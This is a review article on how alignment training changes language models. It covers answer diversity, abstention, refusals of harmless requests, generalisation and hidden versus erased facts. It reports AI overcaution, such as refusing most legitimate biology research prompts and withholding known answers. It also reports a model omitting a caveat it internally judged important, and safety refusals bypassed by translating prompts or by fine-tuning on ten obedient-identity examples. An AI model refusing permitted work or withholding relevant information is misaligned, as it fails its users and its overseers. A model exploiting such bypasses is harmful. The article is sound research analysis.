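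Kirsten and colleagues continued the exclusion method for 100 rounds. On average, Gemini 3 gave 88 valid names per prompt, Llama 3.1 gave 69, Qwen 3 gave 31 and Qwen 2.5 gave 26. When simply asked to name a physicist, Gemini 3 gave 97 valid names under exclusion but only one name across 100 ordinary samples. Since 100 rounds can yield at most 100 names, it could probably have named many more.

When pressed for more answers, the models failed to add a new name in 22% of rounds. They repeated someone they had been told to avoid in 17% of rounds and named nobody in 5%. The failure rate ranged from 5% for Gemini 3 to 42% for Qwen 3. New names could also be wrong, so more variety is only useful to someone who can tell which answers are right. Of the new names from Qwen 2.5, a small model with 3 billion parameters, 71% were invalid, and at one point it cited Aristotle as a well-known woman philosopher.

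#### Mathematical proofs

The other task used nine mathematical problems, each with several known proofs. Kirsten and colleagues drew ten answers per problem from each model and had GPT-5 classify the method used in each. When asked to prove that there are infinitely many primes, models repeatedly gave Euclid's proof, although mathematicians have published at least 200 proofs. For Fermat's little theorem, the GPT models tended to use Euler's theorem, while the Gemini models used induction. A student might therefore see only one method, and which one could depend on the chatbot they use.

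The researchers did not ask the models for alternative proofs, so this part of the study measures only the proofs the models offer by default, not how many they could produce if asked. The classifier also ignored whether a proof was correct, so the count includes any method attempted, even in an invalid proof.

#### Why the two studies disagree

Lake and colleagues asked questions that allow several views in one answer. Kirsten and colleagues mostly asked for one person or one proof, so a model could not make up for repetition by writing a longer response. Alignment may therefore broaden answers to "What are the arguments about this?" while leaving answers to "Name a physicist" very narrow. This narrowness matters most across many users, because a whole class could ask the same question and learn only about Einstein, even though each student alone would lose little.

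Kirsten and colleagues tested no base models, so their results can't show that alignment caused this narrowness. Einstein appears far more often in ordinary text than most other physicists, so a base model would probably favour him too. Lake and colleagues, Lin and colleagues, and Laubrock compared base models with their aligned versions, but none counted how many valid names each version could give. Running the exclusion test on both versions of a model such as Llama 3.1 8B would fill this gap.

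### Counting factual claims

Names and proofs are a small part of what people ask about. In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), Wright, Masud and colleagues measured the variety of factual claims in longer answers. They gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics, ranging from general subjects such as democracy to people and events in 12 countries. A language model split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, and software grouped the claims that meant the same thing.

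They then calculated the *Hill–Shannon diversity*, a measure from ecology:

D = exp( −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ )

Here pᵢ is the share of claims in group i, and D is the effective number of different claims. D equals the number of groups if all are equally common, and is lower if a few dominate. The formula is like that of the branching factor, but it counts meanings instead of tokens, so rewording a claim does not raise the score. A long answer also scores higher if it contains many points.

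A fixed-size sample can miss more of the rare claims from a varied source than from a repetitive one. Wright and colleagues therefore estimated how much of each source's full range their sample covered, then reduced the samples to equal coverage.

Newer models generally produced more varied claims than older ones, except in the Qwen family. Gemma 3 and GPT-5 showed the largest increases in variety over the previous generation. All of these models were aligned, so continued post-training work has not made assistants steadily narrower. If newer models write longer answers, some of the increase could come from gathering more points into each answer, as Lake and colleagues describe.

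Web search results were still more varied than the output of GPT-5, the most varied system. Up to 40 Google results on each topic had an average diversity of 3,110, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5. The gap is at least 18.7%, and probably larger because the search samples were less complete. Models without search results averaged about 940, and giving them search results added about 660.

Smaller models produced more varied output than larger ones, with a difference of about 400 effective claims between the smallest and largest size groups. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorise more and so repeat the same material. But they did not check whether the claims were true, so some of the small models' extra variety may be mistakes.

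A high total can also leave out some groups' knowledge. For topics tied to eight countries, Wright and colleagues matched the models' claims to Wikipedia in English and in the local language. For five countries, the answers covered a significantly wider range of claims from the English version than from the local one. The local version had no significant advantage for any country. All the questions were in English, so prompts in the local language might bring out more local knowledge.

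The gap between models and search may have little to do with alignment. The web pages have many authors, while each model has to reproduce what it learned from them, so a base model might also fall short of search. Wright and colleagues tested only aligned models, so they could compare the variety of different assistants' output but not determine how much variety each model had before alignment.

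## When does an aligned model know something but decline to say it?

Developers train assistants to refuse harmful requests, to say "I don't know" instead of guessing, and to answer sensitive questions cautiously. Each habit can lower a model's score on a knowledge test even if the facts are still in its weights. In recent tests, models seldom refused ordinary harmless requests, but some refused more than half of legitimate biology research requests. Some models almost always answered factual questions, while others abstained more than half the time.

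### What the training rewards

In alignment fine-tuning, raters or a reward model score a refusal above a helpful reply when a request could cause harm, so the model learns to refuse such requests. It can also start refusing similar requests that are harmless, such as a chemistry student's question. A knowledge test gives the model zero for that refusal, even if it knows the answer.

A model can withhold more or less information without any change to its weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block some requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted users, so a biologist with access may get an answer that Fable 5.1 would block. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to make a similar distinction between users.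 The model can refuse a wider range of requests from those the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

Abstention depends on what "I don't know" earns. Suppose a right answer earns R, a wrong one W and an abstention A. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns more on average than abstaining when

p > (A − W) / (R − W)

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing never lowers the score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame this scoring for the confident false answers that survive post-training. If a wrong answer instead loses one point and an abstention still scores zero, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% confident. If a wrong answer loses three points, that threshold rises to 75%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning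 When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested similar scoring as a reward in reinforcement learning. Moderate rewards for abstaining cut wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

Hedging is harder to score. For example, a model might reply that several Manchester bands played early gigs at the Boardwalk, without naming Oasis. Training could encourage this if raters penalise a confident mistake more than a vague answer. Raters' preference for familiar text could similarly favour the standard view of a disputed subject. However, the survey *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, so preference training can also discourage a model from admitting ignorance.

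Anthropic found a few cases in which a model left out a caveat that it appeared to represent internally as important. Its researchers examined transcripts that their monitoring had flagged, mostly from an early version of Mythos 5.1, using a tool that translates the model's internal activity into words. These cases suggest that a model can omit relevant information it has available, but a sample of flagged transcripts cannot show how often this happens.

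### How abstention changes a knowledge score

Three hypothetical models have identical knowledge and differ only in which of the same 100 questions they answer. If a model answers, its chance of being right is 95% on each of 40 questions, 60% on each of another 20, and 5% on each of the remaining 40.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, attempted questions | Right minus wrong |
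|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 52 | 48 | 0 | 52% | 52% | 4 |
| Answers if more likely right than wrong | 50 | 10 | 40 | 50% | 83% | 40 |
| Answers only when at least 90% sure | 38 | 2 | 60 | 38% | 95% | 36 |

When scored on all questions, the most cautious model appears to know 14 fewer facts than the one that always answers. It appears almost twice as knowledgeable when only attempted questions count, because it skips the hard ones. Multiple-choice exams, such as those in OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4 before and after RLHF, are less affected by this because every question calls for a choice.

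The last column gives a net score that penalises wrong answers but not abstentions. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual recall across many professional and academic subjects, scores models on the same principle. Such a score measures both a model's knowledge and its judgement about when to answer.

Supporters of abstention argue that it prevents false answers. In the example, the most cautious model gives 46 fewer wrong answers than the one that always answers, but also 14 fewer right ones. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about 0.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good. But most of the benefit comes from skipping the 40 nearly hopeless questions. Going from the middle row to the bottom one prevents only eight more wrong answers and loses 12 right ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 1.5 times as much harm as a right one does good,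 which may be true for questions about drug doses but not for trivia.

The threshold also works only if the model's confidence predicts its accuracy. A poorly calibrated model could withhold correct answers and still give false ones confidently.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Anthropic tested its models on requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages that touch on sensitive subjects but are appropriate to answer. The table shows how often each model refused, first through the API, which gives developers direct access, and then on claude.ai, where a system prompt adds standing instructions.

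| Model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% |

Every model refused more often on claude.ai. That setting also raised the share of harmful requests that Fable 5.1 handled safely from 94.67% to 99.53%, so a small rise in unnecessary refusals came with a larger gain in safety. The tests did not include the separate classifiers that screen conversations in the finished products. Anthropic acknowledges that these classifiers will keep blocking some harmless requests, so the table probably understates how often users of Fable 5.1 fail to get an answer.

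Refusals were far more common in *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests models on biology research prompts. Three models refused more than half of the prompts written as legitimate requests. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of these but only 51.9% of the borderline prompts, so its refusals did not track risk well. Across all models and risk levels, 30.2% of responses were refusals. Another 15.8% only partly answered the prompt, which a count of refusals would miss.

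The two tests used different prompts and models, so their results don't contradict each other. Refusals can be common in one field even when an average over 16 areas is close to zero. A biologist would notice refusals that hardly affect the score on a general knowledge test.

### Abstention on factual questions

In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B appear equally knowledgeable, since each gave a response that fitted the person or thing it was asked about 38.8% of the time. But Gemma gave nearly twice as many false responses because it rarely abstained. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found a similar contrast between Llama and Qwen models on PopQA.

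Some larger models almost always answer, even on obscure subjects. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) includes questions about facts that rarely appear on the web, such as how many goals Sun Jihai scored in the Premier League. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of an Anthropic system card, gives results for Claude Mythos Preview on a set of hard factual questions called 100Q-Hard.

| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Accuracy, attempted questions |
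|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGHaluBench | Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8% | 30.0% | 31.2% | 56% |
| KGHaluBench | Gemma 2 9B | 38.8% | 58.7% | 2.5% | 40% |
| PopQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 16.4% | 20.7% | 62.9% | 44% |
| PopQA | Qwen3-4B | 14.8% | 83.6% | 1.6% | 15% |
| FlagEval | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 75.0% | 22.4% | 2.6% | 77% |
| FlagEval | Gemini 3 Pro preview | 89.7% | 10.3% | 0% | 90% |
| 100Q-Hard | Claude Mythos Preview | 60.1% | 27.0% | 12.9% | 69% |

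Where a source reports only two of the three shares, the third is 100% minus their sum. The tests differ in difficulty, so models can be compared only within the same test.

Model size does not explain which models abstain. In *KGHaluBench*, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions. *AbstentionBench* (2025) compared Llama 3.1 models from 8B to 405B and found that larger ones were no better at abstaining when they should. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025), models abstained more when the prompt's instructions favoured caution.

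A change in abstention can look like a change in knowledge. On AA-Omniscience, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score of 0.57 was slightly lower than Mythos 5's, but the difference was within the margin of error. Someone who saw only the extra right answers might conclude that the newer model knew more. Similarly, The Next Web (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2%, but the drop alone doesn't show whether the model knew more or abstained more.

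### Do abstentions hide right answers?

To measure how many correct answers a model withholds by abstaining, researchers need to know what it would have answered. *Know2Guess* (2026) counts every abstention on an answerable question as unnecessary. Mistral Small 3.2 abstained on 3.6% of answerable questions, Qwen3.5-9B on 5.7% and Qwen3-8B on 36.0%. But an answerable question may still be too hard for a particular model. Mistral Small attempted nearly all the answerable questions and got only 44.2% right, so many of Qwen3-8B's abstentions may have prevented mistakes.

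*DeclineCraft* (2026) compares models before and after extra training to abstain. Its questions come with retrieved documents, though models may also answer from memory. After training with a method called Trust-Align, accuracy on answerable questions fell from 49.1% to 22.7% for a 3B model and from 57.9% to 24.5% for a 7B model. The 7B model abstained on 401 answerable questions. Before the training, it had answered 52.4% of those correctly, so it now declined to answer about 210 questions it had previously gotten right.

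Those 401 questions were only slightly harder for the starting model than the average answerable question, so the abstentions had little to do with what the model knew. Trust-Align trains a model to abstain whenever the documents do not contain the answer, even if the model remembers it. That is the right behaviour for a user who wants answers only from the documents, but it makes the model a poor source for anything it knows that the documents leave out.

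Other training methods hide less of what a model knows. *Abstain-R1* (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward both correct answers and justified abstentions. On questions about world knowledge, the model declined far more of the unanswerable ones, and its accuracy on the rest dropped only slightly. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) studied fine-tuning data matched to what a model already knows and checked for false refusals.

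Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) included matched base and aligned models in their study of logic questions, *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*. They gave three aligned models true-or-false questions that all had definite answers, and added "Unknown" as a third option. The models abstained 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word, such as "Cerulean", had nearly the same effect, so some abstentions were a response to the form of the prompt.

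When Ling and colleagues removed the option to abstain, the models got about 66% of the questions they had abstained on right. The researchers conclude that the models could have answered these questions, but guessing between the two remaining options would get 50% right. Corrected for guessing, the models worked out an estimated third of the answers (2 × 0.66 − 1 = 0.32), so in roughly two-thirds of the abstentions they would otherwise have been guessing.

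Ling and colleagues also compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 4. Among the smaller models, the tuned versions abstained more but were also more accurate. At 26B and 31B, the gap in abstention had largely closed. These results may not apply to factual questions. On MMLU, the three aligned models chose "Unknown" only 1.4% to 2.4% of the time and lost at most 0.6 points of accuracy.

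### Does abstention fall hardest on rare knowledge?

Models should abstain most often on rare facts, because they get those wrong most often. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the pretraining data, a base model can be expected to give false answers about at least 20% of birthdays. The complaint that aligned models withhold rare knowledge is therefore fair only if, among facts they would have got right, they abstain more often on rare ones than on common ones.

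Badhe and colleagues claim in their survey that RLHF makes models hedge or abstain on obscure questions, but the papers they cite are not about how abstention varies with the rarity of a fact. Those papers cover assistant training, the diversity of outputs after RLHF, the alignment tax and instruction tuning with GPT-4. Badhe and colleagues also report the opposite problem, that models often respond to rare topics with fluent falsehoods instead of expressing uncertainty.

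More direct evidence comes from *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), which examines reinforcement learning with a language model as judge. The researchers tested the trained models on 2,569 PopQA questions, mostly about little-known subjects. Some questions asked which country something is in. Among those the original model had been sure of, giving the same answer in at least 31 of 32 samples, the trained Llama models refused to answer 83% and the trained Qwen models 52%.

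Some of that caution came from strict training itself, since models trained with random rejections also refused many questions. But refusal rates were higher still for the models trained with the judges, by 41 percentage points for Llama and 26 for Qwen. These models refused less often than the randomly trained ones on questions about genre and occupation. Training can therefore make a model withhold confident answers about obscure subjects, but the effect also depends on the kind of question.

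*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) suggests a possible mechanism. It found signals inside the base version of Gemma 2 that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and the chat version's refusals depend on the same signals. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" signal in Gemma 2 2B, the model refused nearly every question. Strengthening it could even make a model refuse to discuss a well-known basketball player. Fine-tuning may therefore have linked refusal to a signal that pretraining had already created. If so, an obscure name could trigger a refusal even when the model has stored the fact the user wants.

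*PhantomBench* (2026) adds that a model's behaviour on invented concepts predicts its behaviour on rare real ones. Training a model to abstain on invented concepts could therefore make it abstain on rare real ones too. But alignment need not have this effect. The DeepSeek models in *FlagEval Findings Report* left at most 2.6% of rare-fact questions unanswered, and Gemini 3 Pro answered them all. For those models, false answers posed a greater risk to users than withheld ones.

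## Does alignment make a model generalise more narrowly?

Alignment usually helps a model behave as intended on a wider range of requests, but it can also weaken abilities that the fine-tuning data left out. Researchers use "generalisation" for both effects, so some of their results only appear to conflict. *Transfer* means applying a trained behaviour to new inputs, such as summarising news articles after training on Reddit posts. *Retention* means keeping abilities that the fine-tuning didn't cover, such as recalling the area of a lake.

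Fine-tuning a model on one subject can improve its score on new problems in that subject while lowering its score on a broader test. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics solutions written by a larger model. Its score rose from 63.6% to 75.0% on MATH500, a different set of mathematics problems, but fell from 9.2% to 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. Reinforcement learning on the same questions raised the base model's scores on both tests, to 74.8% on MATH500 and 45.7% on MMLU-Pro.

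These MMLU-Pro scores are a poor measure of knowledge. Most of the questions have ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. A model that scores 1.1% is probably not giving answers in a form the scorer can read. Mathematics training is unlikely to have taught the model law or biology, so most of the rise to 45.7% must come from knowledge it already had.

### Quality and variety under RLHF

The idea that alignment improves generalisation but reduces diversity comes largely from *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023). They compared SFT and RLHF versions of LLaMA 7B on summarisation and instruction following. The summarisation models were trained on Reddit posts and tested on news articles. The instruction-following models were tested on two unfamiliar datasets: AlpacaEval, which draws on a variety of other datasets,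 and Sequential Instructions, whose requests each contain several steps.

GPT-4 compared every response with a reference answer. The *generalisation gap* is the model's win rate on familiar inputs minus its win rate on unfamiliar ones.

RLHF beat SFT on every test set. But the gap between performance on familiar and unfamiliar inputs was about the same for both methods on news articles and AlpacaEval, and was clearly smaller for RLHF only on Sequential Instructions. RLHF mostly improved performance on all inputs, rather than reducing the loss on unfamiliar ones.

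The advantage on news also depends on GPT-4's judgement. In a check on 25 articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF summary to the reference 24% of the time and the SFT summary 8% of the time. Human raters preferred each to the reference 30% of the time. The sample is too small to overturn the main result, but it doesn't support the claim that people would notice the difference.

Kirk and colleagues measured diversity by sampling 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at temperature 1 and comparing the summaries of the same post. They also compared single summaries of different posts. The table gives their results for OPT 6.7B, an open model from Meta on which they repeated the experiment. The last measure is higher when summaries contradict each other more and imply each other less.

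| Measure of variety | Same post, SFT | Same post, RLHF | Different posts, SFT | Different posts, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sequences | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Meaning, from embeddings | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Contradiction and implication | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The RLHF model wrote nearly the same summary of a post every time, but its summaries of different posts varied as much as the SFT model's. Smaller OPT models and LLaMA 7B lost some variety between posts, though much less than on a single post. Repetition loses little information in this task, because the post largely determines what a good summary contains, but it would lose more if the request were to name a physicist.

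The evidence for a trade-off is also split between the two tasks. RLHF's clearest advantage in the generalisation gap was in instruction following, where early tests found no meaningful difference in diversity, though Kirk and colleagues suspect that their diversity measures work poorly on long responses. In summarisation, RLHF improved the quality of each response but reduced the variety between samples, and the generalisation gaps were similar.

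Kirk and colleagues tried to recover the variety by raising the weight on the KL penalty from 0.05 to as much as 1.0. The summaries instead became more alike, and their quality fell. The formula for the optimum predicts more variety, so training had probably not reached the optimum.

Another method improved quality without further training. The researchers sampled 16 summaries from the SFT model and selected the one the reward model scored highest. The selected summaries beat the RLHF model's, and the SFT model kept all its variety because its weights did not change. The drawback is that the model has to generate 16 summaries to deliver one.

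### More methods, more measures

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) extended this comparison to more training methods and scored factual accuracy separately from other qualities. They started from an SFT version of LLaMA 7B and trained it further with PPO, DPO, KTO or ORPO. KTO learns from single responses labelled good or bad, and ORPO adds a preference term to the ordinary SFT loss. The table shows how often a judge model rated a response at least as factual as the reference, and an overall score for diversity in wording and meaning.

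| Method | Factuality, familiar instructions | Factuality, AlpacaEval | Factuality, Sequential Instructions | Diversity, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 74.0% | 60.5% | 75.8% | 0.536 |
| PPO | 77.6% | 58.9% | 75.4% | 0.536 |
| DPO | 76.5% | 66.2% | 85.0% | 0.522 |
| KTO | 79.7% | 66.9% | 85.8% | 0.500 |
| ORPO | 77.6% | 62.1% | 81.1% | 0.559 |

PPO, the algorithm Kirk and colleagues used for RLHF, was no more factual than SFT on either unfamiliar set. Janiak and colleagues suggest that the win rates in earlier work may partly reflect style or brevity. DPO and KTO did transfer better than SFT, but were slightly less diverse on AlpacaEval. ORPO scored slightly higher than SFT on factuality and diversity on all three instruction sets, so better answers don't always require less variety. When diversity was measured with embeddings alone, every method except ORPO reduced it, a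 result that agrees with Kirk and colleagues.

The generalisation gap is an unreliable measure. Four of the five methods scored higher on Sequential Instructions than on familiar instructions, although the sequential ones are meant to be harder, possibly because their reference answers were easier to match. A model can also have a small gap because it does badly on familiar inputs. In a repeat with Qwen2, the SFT model's factuality was 13 points higher on AlpacaEval than on familiar instructions, while DPO's was 7 points lower and ORPO's 17 points lower. The order of the methods therefore depends on the model they start from.

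The methods differed much more in how well refusals transferred. Models trained with the four methods wrongly complied with 1.5% to 8.5% of harmful requests similar to those in training. On an unfamiliar set, the PPO and DPO models still complied with only 2.0% and 2.4% of harmful requests, but the KTO model complied with 34.3% and the ORPO model with 45.8%. None of the four refused more than 5.2% of harmless requests in any instruction set. Training can therefore teach a model to refuse new harmful requests without making it refuse many harmless ones.

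### Which task does the prompt pose?

*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, proposes an explanation for why training on some tasks makes a model worse at others. Under this hypothesis, a model implicitly infers which task a prompt poses, and fine-tuning biases this inference towards the tasks in the fine-tuning data. The model may therefore keep an old ability but stop applying it.

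Imagine a prompt that lists three questions, each followed by an exact copy of itself, and ends with "What is the capital of Peru?" A base model might continue the pattern and copy the question. An aligned model is more likely to answer "Lima", because its training consisted of answering questions. Bayes' rule gives a simple model of the choice:

P(copy | prompt) / P(answer | prompt) = [ P(copy) / P(answer) ] × [ P(prompt | copy) / P(prompt | answer) ]

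The first ratio on the right compares how common the two tasks are in the model's training, and the second compares how well the prompt fits them. Suppose, for illustration, that the prompt fits copying nine times better than answering. If the tasks are equally common in the base model's training, it copies with a probability of 90%. If fine-tuning makes answering 99 times as common as copying, the probability drops to about 8%, even though the model can copy as well as before.

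Kotha and colleagues first tested their idea in a simplified synthetic setting, where fine-tuning improved the model on the tasks in the fine-tuning data and made it worse on others. They then used *conjugate prompting*, which changes a prompt so that the task looks less like the fine-tuning data but still needs the same ability. This recovered some of the model's pretrained abilities, so fine-tuning had not erased those.

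*In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) reports such a drift during a single training run, in a related experiment with linear regression. A model saw pairs of inputs and outputs that followed a hidden linear rule, and had to predict the next output. For some intermediate numbers of training rules, the model first matched ridge regression, a standard method that also works for new rules. With more training, it moved partway towards the predictions that would be best if only the training rules existed, and its predictions for new rules got worse. This forgetting did not occur with 4,096 or more training rules.

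#### Translating the prompt

Fine-tuning data for real language models is mostly in English, so Kotha and colleagues made prompts look unfamiliar by translating them into other languages. In the example above, suppose translation makes a prompt fit the fine-tuned answering task 50 times less well but doesn't change how well it fits copying. The probability of copying would then rise from 8% to 82%.

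Translation restored the ability to learn from examples in the prompt, which instruction tuning had weakened, and the ability to reason in ordinary language, which fine-tuning on code had weakened. It also brought back harmful content that safety training had suppressed in chatbots such as ChatGPT. This last result is an example of both good retention and poor transfer, because the model could still produce the content when its trained refusal did not carry over to the new language.

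A model may fail a translation test just because it is worse in the other language, so failure doesn't show that it has lost the ability being tested. Thede and colleagues found that further instruction tuning can itself weaken a model's other languages.

Task inference also does not fully explain Gemma 3's poor recall of areas. Recall was no better in a chat, where a direct question leaves little doubt about the task. Asking for the same areas in several languages would be an easy further test.

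Fine-tuning can also improve task inference. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026), a model learned facts from sentences whose grammar indicated which attribute came next. It then struggled to infer the attribute from examples alone, as one must to complete "Curie: Warsaw, Einstein: Ulm, Darwin:" with a birthplace. After fine-tuning on some subjects, the model could make this inference for other subjects too, which let it recall facts it had retained about them.

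### Does SFT memorise while reinforcement learning generalises?

This slogan comes from Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained Llama 3.2 Vision 11B on a card game and a navigation task. In the game, the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions such as "north", but had to use relative ones such as "left" in the test.

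After initial SFT, the researchers trained one copy of the model with more SFT and a second copy with reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each. The table shows the share of games solved or navigation steps correct under the changed rules.

| Task | Starting point | After reinforcement learning | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
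| Cards, as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, as images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

Reinforcement learning improved every score and SFT reduced every one, but the gains in the card game were small and depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from an automatic checker. In a separate test on the text version, reinforcement learning added 6.0 points with ten rounds of checking and only 0.5 with one round. Without initial SFT, reinforcement learning failed completely, because the starting model gave rambling responses that earned no reward from the checker.

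These experiments rewarded models for correct answers rather than for answers people preferred, so they don't directly test RLHF. They also measured transfer to new rules, not retention of older knowledge.

#### Unchanging instructions

A model that fails when its instructions change may have memorised its training examples, or it may have learned the task but ignore the new instructions. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, used Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, to tell these explanations apart. They trained models to reply "up", "down", "left" or "right", then changed the instructions to require numbers or other symbols. Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of the puzzles with the original commands and none when the commands were renamed. But it solved 93% when the prompt asked for numbers and the scorer still accepted only the old words, so it could still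 do the puzzle and was ignoring the new instructions.

The training instructions had never varied, so the model could learn the task without using them. When the researchers gave the four moves random names in each training example, Qwen solved 84% to 92% of puzzles with unfamiliar names. Adding worked reasoning to the examples raised this to 97% or more, compared with 55% to 76% for reinforcement learning. Worked reasoning also helped with larger puzzles. The gain from varying the names resembles the result of Jang and colleagues' experiment with invented capitals, where practice with several styles of request made new facts easier to retrieve.

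The comparison shows that SFT need not make a model generalise more narrowly, but it covers only two tasks and two models. SFT also benefited somewhat from reinforcement learning, because the worked reasoning came from a model already trained that way on each task. On Sokoban, the Llama version trained with reinforcement learning solved only 43% of even the original puzzles.

#### When to stop, and how much data to use

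In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) reran the card game and tested the model throughout training. Performance under the changed rules peaked early in SFT, at checkpoint 140 of 1,100 for Llama, then fell while performance under the original rules kept improving. Reinforcement learning recovered some of the loss but never beat the early peak, and it helped only if SFT had stopped within a certain range. Chu and colleagues had therefore compared reinforcement learning with SFT that had gone on too long. Developers could easily miss the peak because the usual test loss keeps falling after it.

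Jin and colleagues suggest that the decline occurs partly because SFT makes correct solutions less likely when they are missing from the training data. For example, the cards 2, 3, 4 and 6 make 24 as 6 × 4 × (3 − 2) or as 3 × (6 + 4 − 2). A checker rewards both, but if the training data contains only one, SFT makes the other less likely.

Hou and colleagues point to the amount of data. Their reinforcement learning used eight responses per question, while SFT used only one. When they gave SFT the same number, about 138,000 responses in all, it did about as well as reinforcement learning on reasoning tests outside mathematics. Training on a mixture of examples from two models worked better still, although 90% of the examples came from the model trained with reinforcement learning. The larger datasets may have helped because they included more of the rare ways to solve a problem.

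The evidence still suggests that, under common training conditions, reinforcement learning preserves a model's general abilities better than SFT does. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) tested more than 20 reasoning models and found that those trained with SFT often lost general abilities, while those trained with reinforcement learning mostly kept them. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports a similar pattern when both methods start from the same base model and use the same dataset. But *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) finds that both methods can weaken abilities unrelated to mathematics, though SFT usually does more damage. Reinforcement learning tends to change a model less, as measured by KL divergence from the starting model, which may explain part of its advantage.

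### One trade-off or several?

There are at least four, and they link different variables:

| What improves | What can decline | Is the decline avoidable? |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of each response | Variety between samples for the same prompt | Sometimes: ORPO slightly improved both |
| Skill at the trained task | Abilities outside the training data | Often: reinforcement learning on mathematics also raised MMLU-Pro |
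| Performance under fixed instructions | Performance when the instructions change | Largely: varied prompts prevented most of it |
| Reach of trained refusals | Access to the content they cover | No: restricting access is the aim |

RLHF can improve a model's responses to unfamiliar inputs while making its samples more alike, so a model can generalise well without producing varied output. However, varied training data helped generalisation in the regression, Sokoban and mathematics experiments.

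The losses outside the training data matter most for breadth of knowledge, and these experiments measure them only coarsely. They show that an ability can return when the prompt changes. But an ability such as reasoning may be spread across much of a network and survive changes to the network that would make a single rare fact unreachable.

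## Does fine-tuning erase old facts or hide them?

Fine-tuning can do both, but it hides facts much faster than it erases them. In controlled experiments, models stopped giving most of their old facts within about a hundred training steps (weight updates, each based on one batch of examples). Nearly all the facts were still stored at that point, and the models lost them only gradually. The researchers taught small models invented facts or an invented grammar, so they knew exactly what each model had learned. Nobody has that information about a commercial model, so these experiments are better evidence of how a model can lose facts than of how many it loses through alignment.

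### Spurious forgetting

The term "spurious forgetting" comes from Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, who noticed that a model seemed to lose its safety training and regain it after very little further training. Llama 2 7B Chat resisted every harmful request in a test set. After training on ten examples that gave it an obedient new identity, it resisted none. Training on ten harmful requests paired with refusals then brought the rate back to about 99%. Safety training typically uses more than 100,000 examples, so it is very unlikely that ten could have replaced it. However, a general habit of refusing may be easy to teach, so facts are a stricter test.

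For that test, the team trained a small model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six details such as a birthday, a university and an employer. They taught it to answer questions about these people, then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

To find out how much the model still stored, Zheng and colleagues retrained copies of it on half of the original questions and tested them on the other half. The details are random, so learning one half would barely help a model answer the other, and a model that had lost the facts would have failed. The copies scored nearly 100% when retraining began during those first 150 steps, and 96% when it began at the end, after 62,500 steps. The model had therefore kept almost all the facts it no longer gave in its answers.

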